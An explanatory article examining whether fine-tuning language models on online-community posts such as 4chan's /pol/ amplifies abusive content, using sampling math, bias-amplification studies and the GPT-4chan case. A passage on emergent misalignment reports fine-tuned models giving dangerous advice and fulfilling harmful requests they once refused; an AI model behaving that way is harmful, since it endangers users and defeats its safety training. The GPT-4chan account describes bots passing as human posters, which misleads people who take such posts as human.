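# Whether fine-tuning a language model on a subculture's posts amplifies its most extreme content

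## Fine-tuning on a forum's posts, and what it would mean to amplify them

A language model generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller, specific set of texts, to give it a particular skill or manner of speaking. Some fine-tune on a subculture corpus, a collection of posts from one online community such as a subreddit (a themed forum on Reddit), an imageboard or a religious forum. Researchers do this to study how a community talks or to simulate its discussions. Most such corpora contain some abuse, and it is not obvious how much abuse the fine-tuned model will write.

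The "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, known as /pol/, is a convenient test case. 4chan is an imageboard, a site where mostly anonymous users start threads with an image and a message, and others reply. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 134.5 million posts made on /pol/ between June 2016 and November 2019, scored with Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. About 37% of the posts scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on those posts and generates 1,000 new ones. If about 370 score above 0.5, the model has matched the board's rate. It might instead amplify such content and produce 550 of these posts, or it might produce only 150. There are plausible reasons to expect each result, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to build such a model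 or treat its output as evidence about the board.

### From threads to a model that writes replies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the probability of token i as

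p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model chooses. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next.

Training applies the same next-token prediction to existing text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. It does this in the same way whether the text is an insult or a piece of advice.

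A base model has been trained only on a very large and mixed body of text. Developers train a safety-trained model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. The chatbots that most people use are safety-trained. Fine-tuning on a forum full of insults shifts a base model towards one part of what it can already write, but it works against a safety-trained model's earlier training. Papers sometimes use "base model" loosely. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of machine-written tweets, applies the term to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that had already gone through safety training. "Community-tuned" does not necessarily mean tuned on a forum's posts, either. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), it refers to models that independent developers had modified and shared on the platform Hugging Face, whatever data they had used.

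Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. A now very common alternative, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the best-known version, reports a 10,000-fold cut in the number of trainable weights for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Instead of retraining them, the developer trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original matrix. The two thin matrices have about 131,000 entries between them. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) chose a width of 16 in *RedditPersona* for models of Reddit communities. The original weights keep whatever safety training put into them, but the additions can change how the model behaves as a whole.

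Fine-tuning on a forum first requires cutting its threads into training examples. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, paired each post with a single comment, put a special marker between them, and cut each example off at 128 tokens. Ghaffari and colleagues used a chat format, in which an opening instruction names the community, the user's message contains the post and the comments leading up to the reply, and the member's real reply is the answer for the model to imitate. In *When Detection Fails*, the user's message asks for a casual tweet on a described topic, and a human-written tweet follows, with no thread.

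How the posts are turned into training examples affects what the model can learn. A limit of 128 tokens per example keeps a one-line insult whole but cuts off the end of a long explanation. If every example begins with the community's name, the model may write in the community's style mainly when a prompt contains that name. If each reply becomes one example, members contribute in proportion to how many replies they write, and people who only read contribute nothing.

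The person running a trained model chooses how to draw tokens from its probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps only the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first three rows below give their results. The last row shows the same scores under the settings that Ghaffari and colleagues used to generate replies.

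| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 83.8% | 16.2% | 0% | 0% |

Token C has about a one in seven chance at temperature 1 and no chance in the last row, so the same trained model can produce quite different mixtures of text under different settings. In calibrated sampling, each kind of output appears as often as it does in the training data.

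### Registers, base rates and a ratio

A register is a recognisable way of speaking within a community, such as insult, irony, technical advice or sloganeering. Its base rate is the share of the community's text in that register, which depends on the unit of counting. If insults are short, they may make up 8% of a forum's posts but only 3% of its words.

The base rate also depends on how the register is defined. Papasavva and colleagues found that 37% of /pol/ posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only 27% did on Perspective's scale for severe toxicity, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing. Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2025), in *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, classed as hate 11.2% of half a million posts collected from the same board starting in May 2024. The board may have changed in the years between, but more of the gap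 probably comes from the definition, since hate in their sense targets a group and many /pol/ posts are rude to one other poster. Each of these figures can serve as a base rate, provided that the model's output is measured the same way and the classifier errs equally often on the posts and the output.

The amplification ratio is a register's share of the model's output divided by its share of the community's held-out text, under matched prompts. Held-out text is posts from the same community that the developer kept out of training. If 8% of held-out posts are abusive and 12% of the model's posts are, the ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model writes abuse as often as the community does, and a ratio below 1 means it does so less often.

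Matched prompts are necessary because abuse depends on what people are replying to. A thread about immigration will draw more of it than a thread about water filters, from members and model alike. The fair comparison is between the model's replies to threads it has never seen and the replies members wrote in those same threads. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which studies image classifiers, gives a similar reason for using test data rather than training data as the baseline, which is that doing so separates the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

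A small sample can produce a high ratio by chance. Ghaffari and colleagues generated replies to at most 200 held-out prompts per model, though they were measuring something else. With 200 outputs, a measured share of 12% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5% to 16.5%. That range includes the 8% in the example, so a measured ratio of 1.5 would not show that the model does anything other than copy. With 2,000 outputs, the interval narrows to about 10.6% to 13.4%, and chance alone would not easily explain the excess.

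Research on bias in classifiers, where the term "bias amplification" has a longer history, mostly measures it as a difference rather than a ratio. In an example from *DPA* (2024), women and cooking occur together 67% of the time in a dataset and 90% of the time in a model's predictions, which the paper counts as 23% amplification. As a ratio it would be about 1.34. Either measure can mislead when reported alone. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold amplification, but few readers of 1,000 posts would notice it. The difference is the same for a rise from 60% to 64% as for one from 8% to 12%, but the ratios are 1.07 and 1.5. The base rate also limits how high the ratio can go. At a base rate of 37% it cannot exceed 2.7, because a model cannot write more than 100% of its posts in one register. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) criticised the field's original measure, from 2017, partly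 because it ignored differing base rates. Comparing ratios across forums calls for the same caution, so it is best to report the forum's share and the model's share along with the ratio.

A model with a neutral score can also still behave badly. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) makes this point about its own measure, on which zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the data. Similarly, more than a third of the posts written by a model with a ratio of 1 on /pol/ would still be toxic.

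### Four things that go by the name of amplification

Researchers use "amplify" loosely, to make at least four different claims. Wald and Pfahler remark that large language models tend to amplify the biases of their source material, but a few paragraphs later they base their method on the expectation that a model trained on a biased dataset should show similar biases. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) ask how far a model fine-tuned on Reddit arguments can "replicate and amplify polarizing discourse". The results in their abstract concern how plausible and provocative the model's comments are, which doesn't show whether its output is more polarizing than its training data.

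In the simplest sense, amplification means that the model writes a larger share of its output in an extreme register than the community does, such as 120 abusive posts in 1,000 where members would have written 80. The amplification ratio measures only this sense.

A model could also write exactly 80 abusive posts but make them more severe, using threats where members would have used mild insults. The ratio would still be 1, so detecting the change requires comparing the model's abusive posts with the members', for instance by severity score.

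Fine-tuning may also cause mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few typical answers. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* describes a related fault in decoding methods that favour the most likely words, which produce less diverse text than humans write. On a forum, mode collapse could raise the share of abusive replies if the typical reply is a sneer, since sneers would crowd out technical advice and jokes, or lower it if the typical reply is bland agreement. The model would be a poor likeness of the forum in either case. Even if the abusive share stays at 8%, the abuse itself may become less varied, with one insult replacing fifty different ones.

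Finally, fine-tuning may cause harm outside the forum's topics. A model fine-tuned on a board's political quarrels might give dangerous advice about medicines, or help with a request that it used to refuse. Emergent misalignment is the name for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. Comparing the model's output with held-out posts can't detect it, because the forum has no base rate for such requests. The natural comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Measuring toxicity may also miss this kind of harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model (one of Meta's) fulfilled more harmful requests as fine-tuning on a general dataset went on, while the toxicity of its answers changed comparatively little.

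### Three expectations, and where they part

On one view, the model reproduces the forum, because training rewards it for giving each continuation the probability it has in the data. A well-trained model sampled without distortion should therefore write abuse about as often as the members do.

Others expect a fine-tuned model to exaggerate the forum's dominant or most repeated patterns, so that they make up a larger share of its output than of the corpus. They reason that real models are imperfect and that common sampling settings favour whatever is already likely.

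The third expectation is that a safety-trained model will produce a milder version of the forum. *Text Detoxification* (2025), a paper on rewriting toxic comments, treats it as established that safety training makes language models highly sensitive to toxic content. If a modest amount of fine-tuning removes only part of that sensitivity, the model will pick up the forum's slang and topics, but a smaller share of its posts will be abusive than of the members' posts.

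The first two arguments are about prediction and sampling, and the third is about the starting model, so all three could be right about different systems. The remaining disputes are narrower. One is over the denominator of the ratio, because the forum's rate depends on whether one counts posts, members or what readers see. Another concerns slogans, slurs and copypasta (blocks of text that community members copy and repost, often with small changes). A model may memorise such text, reproducing it word for word or nearly so, but people disagree about whether it then produces the text more often than the members did. People also disagree about how to interpret the behaviour of chatbots trained on Reddit threads, whose offensive replies may be partly due to the prompts as well as the corpus.

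The softening view is particularly weak on how much safety training survives fine-tuning on a forum's posts, and whether the loss affects only style or also how the model handles harmful requests in general. All three depend on toxicity classifiers, which Wald and Pfahler note can mark a text as toxic because it mentions a marginalised group or uses a dialect. A developer who wants to avoid the dispute can delete the abusive posts before training, but this risks removing much of the community's distinctive voice.

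## The case that a fine-tuned model reproduces the forum at its own rates

The case for faithful copying begins with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all positions, and that average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the data.

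### What the loss rewards

Suppose that 8% of replies in a certain kind of thread open with an insult, and that the model gives an insult the probability q. Its average loss on this choice is

−0.08 ln q − 0.92 ln(1 − q)

which comes to 0.295 if q is 4%, 0.279 if q is 8% and 0.287 if q is 12%. A choice among thousands of tokens works the same way. The average loss splits into the unpredictability of the members' own choices, which no model can reduce, and a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero only if the model's probabilities match the members' proportions. A model that exaggerated the insults would predict the forum worse, and so would a model that toned them down.

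However, giving insults a probability of 12% when their actual rate is 8% raises the loss by only about 3%, so a model can come close to the lowest possible loss and still produce a rare register at a noticeably wrong rate.

The same argument applies to whole posts. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If the model gets all of these right, sampling one token at a time produces replies from the same distribution as the members' replies. The model then produces abuse, irony and advice in the members' proportions, even though nobody labelled any post as abusive or gave the model a target share.

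For single tokens there is a further result, which holds even for a model that predicts imperfectly. In many models, the score of token i at position t is w(i)·h(t) + b(i). Here h(t) is a list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far, w(i) is a list of weights belonging to the token, and b(i), the bias term, is a constant that raises or lowers the token's score everywhere. If the token occurs n(i) times in the training text and p(i, t) is the probability the model gives it at position t, then at the lowest point of the total loss L

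∂L/∂b(i) = Σ p(i, t) − n(i) = 0, so Σ p(i, t) = n(i)

where the sum runs over all positions. If a one-token slur occurs 4,000 times in the posts, the probabilities that the trained model gives it also add up to 4,000. The model may put too much of that probability into threads on one topic and too little into threads on another, but the total is right. Otherwise a change in b(i) would lower the loss further, and training would not have reached its lowest point.

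This result applies to the probabilities that the model assigns to posts in its training set, not new threads, with the members' own words as the preceding text. It also requires a temperature of 1 and training that ran until the loss reached its minimum, but developers often stop fine-tuning early so that the model doesn't memorise its examples.

Many recent models, including Meta's Llama family, have no bias term in the output layer. The equivalent condition on w(i) is that Σ p(i, t) h(t) equals the sum of h(t) over the positions where the token occurred. This gives the same equality of totals if some weighted sum of the entries of h(t) is constant across positions. LoRA fine-tuning usually leaves the output layer frozen, so it guarantees neither equality. The general argument still applies because matching the data's proportions lowers the loss, but the model may be too constrained to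 reach them.

### Drawing from the probabilities or picking the likeliest answer

A model with perfect probabilities can still produce the wrong proportions if the software doesn't sample from them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each is a doctor or a nurse. The dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that picks the likeliest label calls every one of them a nurse, so the share of nurses rises from two thirds to 100%. A model that samples its labels calls a random two thirds of them nurses, which preserves the share but lowers accuracy from 67% to 56% (4/9 + 1/9).

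Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the average value of a bias measure in the model's outputs stays within a margin δ of its value in the training data, whatever the mix of labels in that data. The measure could be the share of nurses or the share of toxic replies. If a forum's rate is 8% and δ is one percentage point, a consistently calibrated procedure keeps the amplification ratio between 0.875 and 1.125. They show that a model meets this condition when it samples from learned probabilities that are within δ of the true ones in total variation distance. Picking the most likely label instead of sampling doesn't guarantee this. In the nurse example, the output is 33 points off even though the probabilities are exactly right.

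"Data Feedback Loops" (Taori and Hashimoto) mainly examines what happens when a model's output ends up in the training data for its successor. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. If the training procedure is consistently calibrated, with an error of at most δ that does not grow with more data, the total drift is at most δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ when the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ when it labels 80%. The same loop can arise with forums, because a bot's posts become part of any later archive of the board.

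In Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments, the model's drift depended heavily on the size of its initial error. In one experiment, half of the training images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new examples, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The classifier stayed stable even though it picked the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with an earlier finding that classifiers which fit their training examples almost perfectly tend to reproduce the data's mix of labels on hard cases, as if they were sampling. In the other experiment, a model labelled who was performing an activity in a photograph. In activities where about 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women, and 16 rounds later the share was 97%. With an initial error of 20 points, the theoretical limit on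 drift was 100 points, too high to rule out any outcome.

Conversation models had shown a similar contrast in text five years earlier. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues trained two models, HRED and VHRED, on Twitter conversations and used them to generate replies to held-out conversations. They generated replies both by random sampling and by beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (five, according to an online supplement) and outputs the most probable one. They then ran the same classifier for hate speech and offensive language over the Twitter data and the replies.

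| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter data | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| HRED, sampled | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, sampled | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |

With sampling, the models produced this material at 0.75 to 1.12 times its rate in the Twitter data, which is close to copying. With beam search, models trained on the same data produced it 8 to 60 times less often than it appeared in the data. The differences under sampling were not all due to chance, because the counts imply about 750,000 replies per model, far too many for chance to explain a fall from 0.63% to 0.47%. On a separate scale for biased wording, from 0 to 3, the sampled replies scored somewhat higher than the tweets, at 0.20 and 0.22 against 0.16.

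This is some of the most direct evidence for the reproduction view, but it differs from forum fine-tuning in important ways. Henderson and colleagues trained these models on Twitter alone, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with habits from other text. Their baseline was the whole Twitter dataset rather than people's replies in the same conversations. Their classifier also made mistakes. In a dataset of technical support chats, it marked talk of "killing a process" (stopping a program) as hate speech, which they had to correct for.

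Taori and Hashimoto also tested a model that had already been trained on other text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on 20,000 web sentences of varying toxicity, and had it complete sentences from their first halves. A toxicity classifier marked 23% of the dataset as toxic but only 14.5% of the completions drawn with top-p sampling at 0.9, a ratio of 0.63. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the shortfall must have another cause, perhaps partly the top-p setting and partly incomplete training.

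The same experiment shows that a stable rate can still be wrong. After 13 rounds in which the model's own completions made up 80% of the new data, sampled completions were still 14.5% toxic, while the rate with beam search had fallen to 11.5%. Beam search also became more repetitive. Its average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetition in this setting, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for sampling. Training for five times as many passes through the data made beam search behave more like sampling and reduced the number of quotation marks to 0.8. But a quarter of the five-token sequences in this overtrained model's output also appeared in its training data, and it had become far worse at predicting new text. A model can therefore get closer to the right rates while representing the community less well in other ways.

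### Safety-trained models after 2,000 tweets

The loss argument implies that, with enough training, a safety-trained model should end up at the same proportions as a base model. *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko's study of machine-written tweets, suggests that this can take surprisingly little fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models on either 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019 on random topics, with five passes through the data. The cost ranged from 3 cents to $26 per model.

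The comparison used 11,000 human tweets on eleven contentious subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and each model wrote a tweet from the same description before and after fine-tuning. This is close to the matched prompts needed for a fair ratio. The table gives average scores for offensive language and hashtag use. The human tweets scored 0.021 on offensive language and 0.071 on hashtags.

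| Model | Offensive language before | Offensive language after | Hashtags before | Hashtags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0086 | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0085 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Before fine-tuning, all four models used at most about half as much offensive language as people did. Afterwards they used 0.90 to 1.05 times as much as people did. About 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word. The original models almost never swore, but the fine-tuned models swore at nearly the human rate. The GPT models learned this from tweets mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation filter for training data.

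Hashtags moved the other way, with the model using fewer than the human comparison tweets. This is probably because researchers had collected some of the comparison tweets by searching for particular hashtags, so every tweet on feminism contained at least one. The training tweets were an ordinary mixture, so a model that copied them faithfully would also use fewer hashtags, and its low score would not count against the reproduction view. This difference between the training and comparison tweets affects how to read the whole table.

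But the same mismatch weakens the result on offensive language. The models matched the rate in a sample they had never seen, while the reproduction view predicts that they would match the tweets they trained on. Perhaps people swear about as often in random tweets as in tweets about Brexit. If random tweets are milder, the models used offensive language at a higher rate than their training data did, although the contentious prompts might account for that. A stricter test would prompt the models with topics from held-out 2019 tweets and compare the output with those tweets.

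Even so, this is strong evidence against the idea that safety training always leaves a fine-tuned model much milder than people. But it concerns a register that makes up a few per cent of the text, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model were fine-tuned on a board where more than a third of posts are toxic.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known model of an online subculture is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released in June 2022. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available base model with six billion weights, on the 134.5 million /pol/ posts collected by Papasavva and colleagues. According to his model card, *gpt-4chan*, he trained it for one pass through the data, and its intended use is "to reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data". If fine-tuning reproduces a forum's own rates anywhere, it should do so here, because the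 corpus was very large and GPT-J had no safety training to overcome.

In a video that The Next Web reported on, Kilcher said "the model was good — in a terrible sense" and that it captured the mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust in most posts on /pol/. He then used it to run bots on the board. In one day, ten bots wrote more than 15,000 replies, over 10% of all posts on the board that day. After a second run, the total passed 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Users identified one bot within about 48 hours, but according to Kilcher most did not notice the other nine.

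GPT-4chan's many replies with no text revealed that it was a bot. Members of the board also post replies without text, but they usually attach an image, which GPT-4chan could not do. The model had presumably learned from a text-only version of the board that people often leave the text blank. It may even have left replies blank about as often as members do, but almost no member posts a reply with neither text nor an image. Matching a rate in the training data makes a model resemble the forum only if the data also includes what makes the behaviour normal there, in this case the images.

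Kilcher's claim of fidelity rests on impression, as does most of what others wrote about the model. Vee's essay *Automated Trolling* (2022) describes people getting a racial slur in reply to an innocuous phrase, or a rant about illegal immigrants in reply to "hi". Vee also notes that Kilcher showed only the tamest output in his main video and linked to the rest. People who wanted to shock picked the worst replies, and Kilcher had reason to pick mild ones, so neither set of examples shows how often the model produced abuse. A bare "hi" is also unlike the threads the model trained on. The bots passed for members, but this shows only that their individual posts were plausible. They could have passed while writing twice as much abuse as the board, or half as much.

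Researchers could measure the amplification ratio by having the model write just a few thousand replies to held-out threads, then scoring those and the members' own replies with the same classifier. Until someone publishes such a comparison, GPT-4chan is a clear example of a model picking up a community's manner, but weak evidence about how often such a model produces extreme content compared with the forum's members.

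Kilcher also pointed to the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. He said that GPT-4chan was "significantly better" at truthful answers than GPT-J and GPT-3, while The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, described it as slightly ahead of other models on the multiple-choice version. Critics replied that smaller models tend to score higher on this test because larger ones have learned more of the misconceptions. That could explain why GPT-4chan, with six billion weights, beat the much larger GPT-3, but not why it beat GPT-J, which is the same size. On the multiple-choice version with a single correct answer, however, GPT-4chan scored 0.225, about the same as random guessing (0.226). Fine-tuning may have weakened GPT-J's tendency to choose popular false answers without teaching it any true ones. Kilcher himself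 suggested that the result might reflect the test more than the model. Either way, the score doesn't show whether the model wrote slurs as often as the board did.

### Partial training and a model that reads its own output

Fine-tuning starts from a model with its own tendencies, and a short run may move it only part of the way towards the forum's. The result is roughly a weighted average of the two. Suppose the starting model would write abuse in 1% of its replies, the forum's rate is 8%, and training has covered 70% of the distance. The fine-tuned model will then write abuse in 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9% of its replies, or 0.74 times the forum's rate.

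Partial training leaves the model's rate of abuse above the forum's when the forum is milder than the starting model. If 0.5% of the posts on a religious forum are abusive and 2% of the starting model's replies are, the partly trained model ends up at 0.95%, or 1.9 times the forum's rate. That would look like amplification of the forum's worst content, but the excess would come from the web text used in the model's earlier training. Giving the starting model the same prompts would show where the excess came from.

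Partial training probably explains some of the shortfall in the GPT-2 experiment. Taori and Hashimoto say that the later models, which had more data, came closer to the dataset's level of toxicity, and that this kept the rate from falling further. However, fine-tuning doesn't change every habit by the same amount. *When Detection Fails* reports that GPT-4o used nearly ten times as many emojis as the human tweets before fine-tuning and about one and a half times as many afterward, while its offensive language reached the human level. The extra emojis may be a habit left over from before fine-tuning, or the 2019 training tweets may have contained more of them.

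The other weakness is that during training the model predicts every token from text that members wrote, whereas during generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens. A small early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike anything in the corpus. If its probabilities are off by 0.5 percentage points (again in total variation distance) at each of 30 tokens, the share of abusive replies could be off by as much as 15 points. The error will usually be much smaller, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel, but the loss does not directly prevent errors from accumulating.

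Errors can also build up from post to post. Suppose that on a forum the next post is abusive 5% of the time after a civil post and 40% of the time after an abusive one. If these probabilities are a and b, the long-run share of abusive posts is a / (a + 1 − b), or 7.7%. If a model learns 6% and 45% instead, 9.0% of its replies to members will be abusive. When it writes the whole thread itself, the share rises to 9.8% because its extra abusive posts lead to more of them. A model that learned 4% and 35% would produce too few abusive posts, 6.4% in reply to members and 5.8% alone.

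The case for reproduction is therefore stronger when a model writes single replies in threads full of human posts than when it simulates a whole community. GPT-4chan's bots wrote about four posts per thread on a live board, so much of what they read came from members. In a simulation where models answer only each other, no human posts would pull the conversation back towards the forum's rate.

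## The case that a fine-tuned model exaggerates the forum's dominant patterns

The argument for faithful copying depends on sampling each token in proportion to its probability. Developers often choose settings that favour likely tokens instead, and many start from a chat model whose earlier training has narrowed its range of answers. Either choice can make a forum's common patterns more common in the output than in the posts. Whether either choice also amplifies the forum's most extreme content depends largely on how members word it.

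### Picking the likeliest answer

Researchers first measured this kind of exaggeration in systems that label photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to name the activity in a picture and the person performing it. In the training photographs of cooking, the cook was a woman 67% of the time. In the trained model's labels for new photographs, the cook was a woman 84% of the time.

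As in the example of the nurses and doctors, this happens because the model outputs only the most likely label. Suppose that half of the cooking photographs show clearly who is cooking and the other half give no clue. In the clear half, the model correctly labels 67% of the cooks as women. In the other half, "woman" is always the more likely label, so the model labels every cook as a woman. Overall, it labels 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100%, or about 84%, of the cooks as women. The real model combines many cues, but it exaggerates the pattern for the same reason.

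The size of the effect varied widely between activities. Men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the model's labels. Among people serving, their share fell from 40% to 12%. The majority's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, or 7 points for activities in which one gender already made up at least 70%. However, Zhao and colleagues found an increase in only 46% of activities, so always picking the most likely answer doesn't widen every gap.

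The direction of the shift depends on which group is in the majority. In Taori and Hashimoto's retraining experiment, activities with mostly men became more male. After 16 rounds, the model labelled fewer than 10% of people as women in activities where the real figure was 20% to 40%.

A model that always gives the most likely reply would exaggerate whichever kind of reply is most common on a forum, which on most forums is not abuse. This fits the results of Henderson and colleagues, whose Twitter models produced far less hate speech when the software searched for the most likely reply. Such a model would exaggerate abuse only in threads where abuse is the most likely reply.

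Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining the model. They adjusted its predictions across the whole test set to bring each activity's gender shares within five points of the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, although men's share of the predicted cooks rose only to 20%. The simplest counterpart for a text generator is calibrated sampling.

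### What a temperature of 0.7 does

Many people who run a fine-tuned model set the temperature below 1, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. If an option has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Ghaffari and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which gives an exponent of about 1.43.

Suppose that 60% of a forum's replies are advice, 30% are jokes and 10% are threats. Raising these shares to the power 1.43 and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 69%, 26% and 5%. Threats, the most extreme replies, lose nearly half their share because they are the rarest. Adding top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove them entirely, because advice and jokes already make up 95% of replies. Even on /pol/, where 37% of posts scored as toxic, applying the same power to just two categories, toxic and non-toxic, would lower the toxic share to 32%.

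The result can be very different when one register has a fixed wording. Suppose 30% of replies are the same slogan and the other 70% are spread evenly over 100 ordinary phrasings, at 0.7% each. At temperature 0.7, the slogan's weight is 0.179, the same as the jokes' weight. Each ordinary phrasing has a weight of 0.00083, so all 100 together have 0.083. The slogan's share rises from 30% to 68%, although nothing in the model's training favoured it.

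The table compares this case with two others at the same temperature.

| Register | Its wording | Wording of the other replies | Share at temperature 1 | Share at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | One fixed formula | 100 phrasings | 30% | 68% |
| Insults | 100 different insults | One polite formula | 30% | 4% |
| Insults | One stock insult | 400 phrasings | 8% | 28% |

A register that makes up 30% of the forum can therefore more than double or almost disappear, depending only on how varied its wording is. When each register consists of equally likely phrasings, the probability of a typical phrasing is the register's share divided by its number of phrasings. Lowering the temperature favours the register whose typical phrasing is more probable. At 0.7, that register's odds against the other are multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities raised to the power 0.43. For the slogan, the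 ratio is 0.3 / 0.007, or about 43, which multiplies its odds by 5.

Lowering the temperature therefore favours text that is common or uniformly worded, and it favours extreme text only when that text has one of these properties. A stock insult that members repeat word for word hundreds of times could take up a much larger share of the output, as in the table's last row, while a long, inventive threat would take up a smaller one.

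These examples treat a whole reply as a single choice, but real software applies the temperature to one token at a time, which can change the outcome. Suppose all 100 ordinary phrasings begin with the same word and the slogan begins with a different one. The first token then has a 70% chance of starting an ordinary phrasing and a 30% chance of starting the slogan, and a temperature of 0.7 lowers the slogan's share to 23%. If the ordinary phrasings are spread evenly over ten different first words, the slogan's share rises to 44%. It reaches 68% only if all 100 begin with different words. The effect on a real forum depends on how early in a post the wordings diverge, so measuring it reliably requires generating replies at both temperatures and counting how often the slogans appear.

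### Models that are narrow before they see any forum text

Chat models often repeat themselves even at a temperature of 1, so sampling settings can't explain all of their repetition. The usual explanation is mode collapse during the training after the base-model stage.

This further training usually includes instruction training, in which the model learns from example questions and answers, and often preference training, in which it learns to produce answers that people or a scoring program rate highly. If preference training aimed only for the highest average score, the model would end up giving the single best-rated answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If an answer starts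 with a probability of 1% and scores one point higher than all the others, a β of 0.2 raises its probability to about 60%, so the raters' preferences have largely replaced the original proportions.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how repetitive language models are on open-ended requests. They gave 100 such requests to each of more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They used a separate model to score how similar in meaning the answers were, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For the 25 models in their main results, in 79% of cases a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two from the same developer produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

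A later reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this finding but finds a smaller effect. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In 80.5% of the answers, time was a river. The rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles, so the models could produce other metaphors but rarely did. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt made the answers more diverse.

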